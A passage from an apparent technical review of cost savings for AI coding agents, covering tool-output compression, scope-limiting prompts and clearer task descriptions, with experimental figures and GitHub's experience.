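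Compression removed 38.4% of tool output, but this could save only about 1.3% of the total cost at most, because tool output made up just 3.3% of it. The harness's fixed instructions and tool descriptions accounted for 74.7%. Compression sometimes caused extra searches and test runs, which were enough to cancel the saving. Across tasks, the amount of output removed was only weakly correlated with the change in cost (0.15). The runs averaged about 4.5 turns. In longer runs, tool output takes a larger share of the cost, so compression could save more.

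Compression can also corrupt the agent's work without warning. In some runs, the agent passed search results to a command that counts lines, but the compressor had replaced the lines with a ranked summary, so the count was wrong. In others, the compressor altered text that the agent had to quote exactly to edit a file.

GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports the same problem in a commercial product. Early versions of GitHub's compressor made the model repeat work or open the full saved output, which raised the cost and lowered the success rate. GitHub stopped compressing git diff, the command that lists an agent's changes, after agents kept reopening the original output. Agents need that list to review their own patches, so shortening it interferes with self-correction. GitHub now compresses selectively because the output of installing,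 building and testing software is often repetitive, while output that resembles source code usually isn't.

Instructions to do less carry a similar risk. Weinberger and Hozez tested a prompt that defined the scope of the task, asked for the smallest sufficient change and told the agent when to stop. On clearly specified tasks, the prompt didn't reduce diagnosis or final testing, but it saved little, lowering the amount of reasoning for only one model. On a task with an ambiguous description, three of five runs with the prompt failed the hidden tests, compared with none of five without it. The failed runs never opened the repository's requirements file, which contained the missing details.

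Five runs each are too few to rule out chance, but the unopened file makes the explanation convincing. Weinberger and Hozez recommend that such prompts also tell the agent to look for evidence in the repository when the description is unclear. For example, a prompt can limit repeated tests without limiting how much the agent reads.

### Clearer task descriptions

A longer prompt can save money if the added words replace work the agent would otherwise do. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) tested eleven descriptions of each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks, running Kimi K3 15 times on each description at each of three effort levels. Cutting a full specification down to a short account of what the user wants raised the cost by 29.7%, and by 115% on one task. The solve rate didn't change measurably, though four of the five tasks were so easy that Kimi K3 solved them at least 98%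 of the time.

Concrete examples of correct behaviour mattered more than general statements of it. Removing the test cases written in words (given this situation, when this happens, then expect that) raised the number of turns by 7.0%, while removing the general success criteria made no measurable difference. The increase from removing the test cases was 20.1% at low effort and 2.1% at maximum effort. At low effort, the cheapest description on four of the five tasks was the raw output of a failing test. Such a test also gives the agent a check that doesn't depend on its own reading of the issue, and provides the signal the effort ladder needs.
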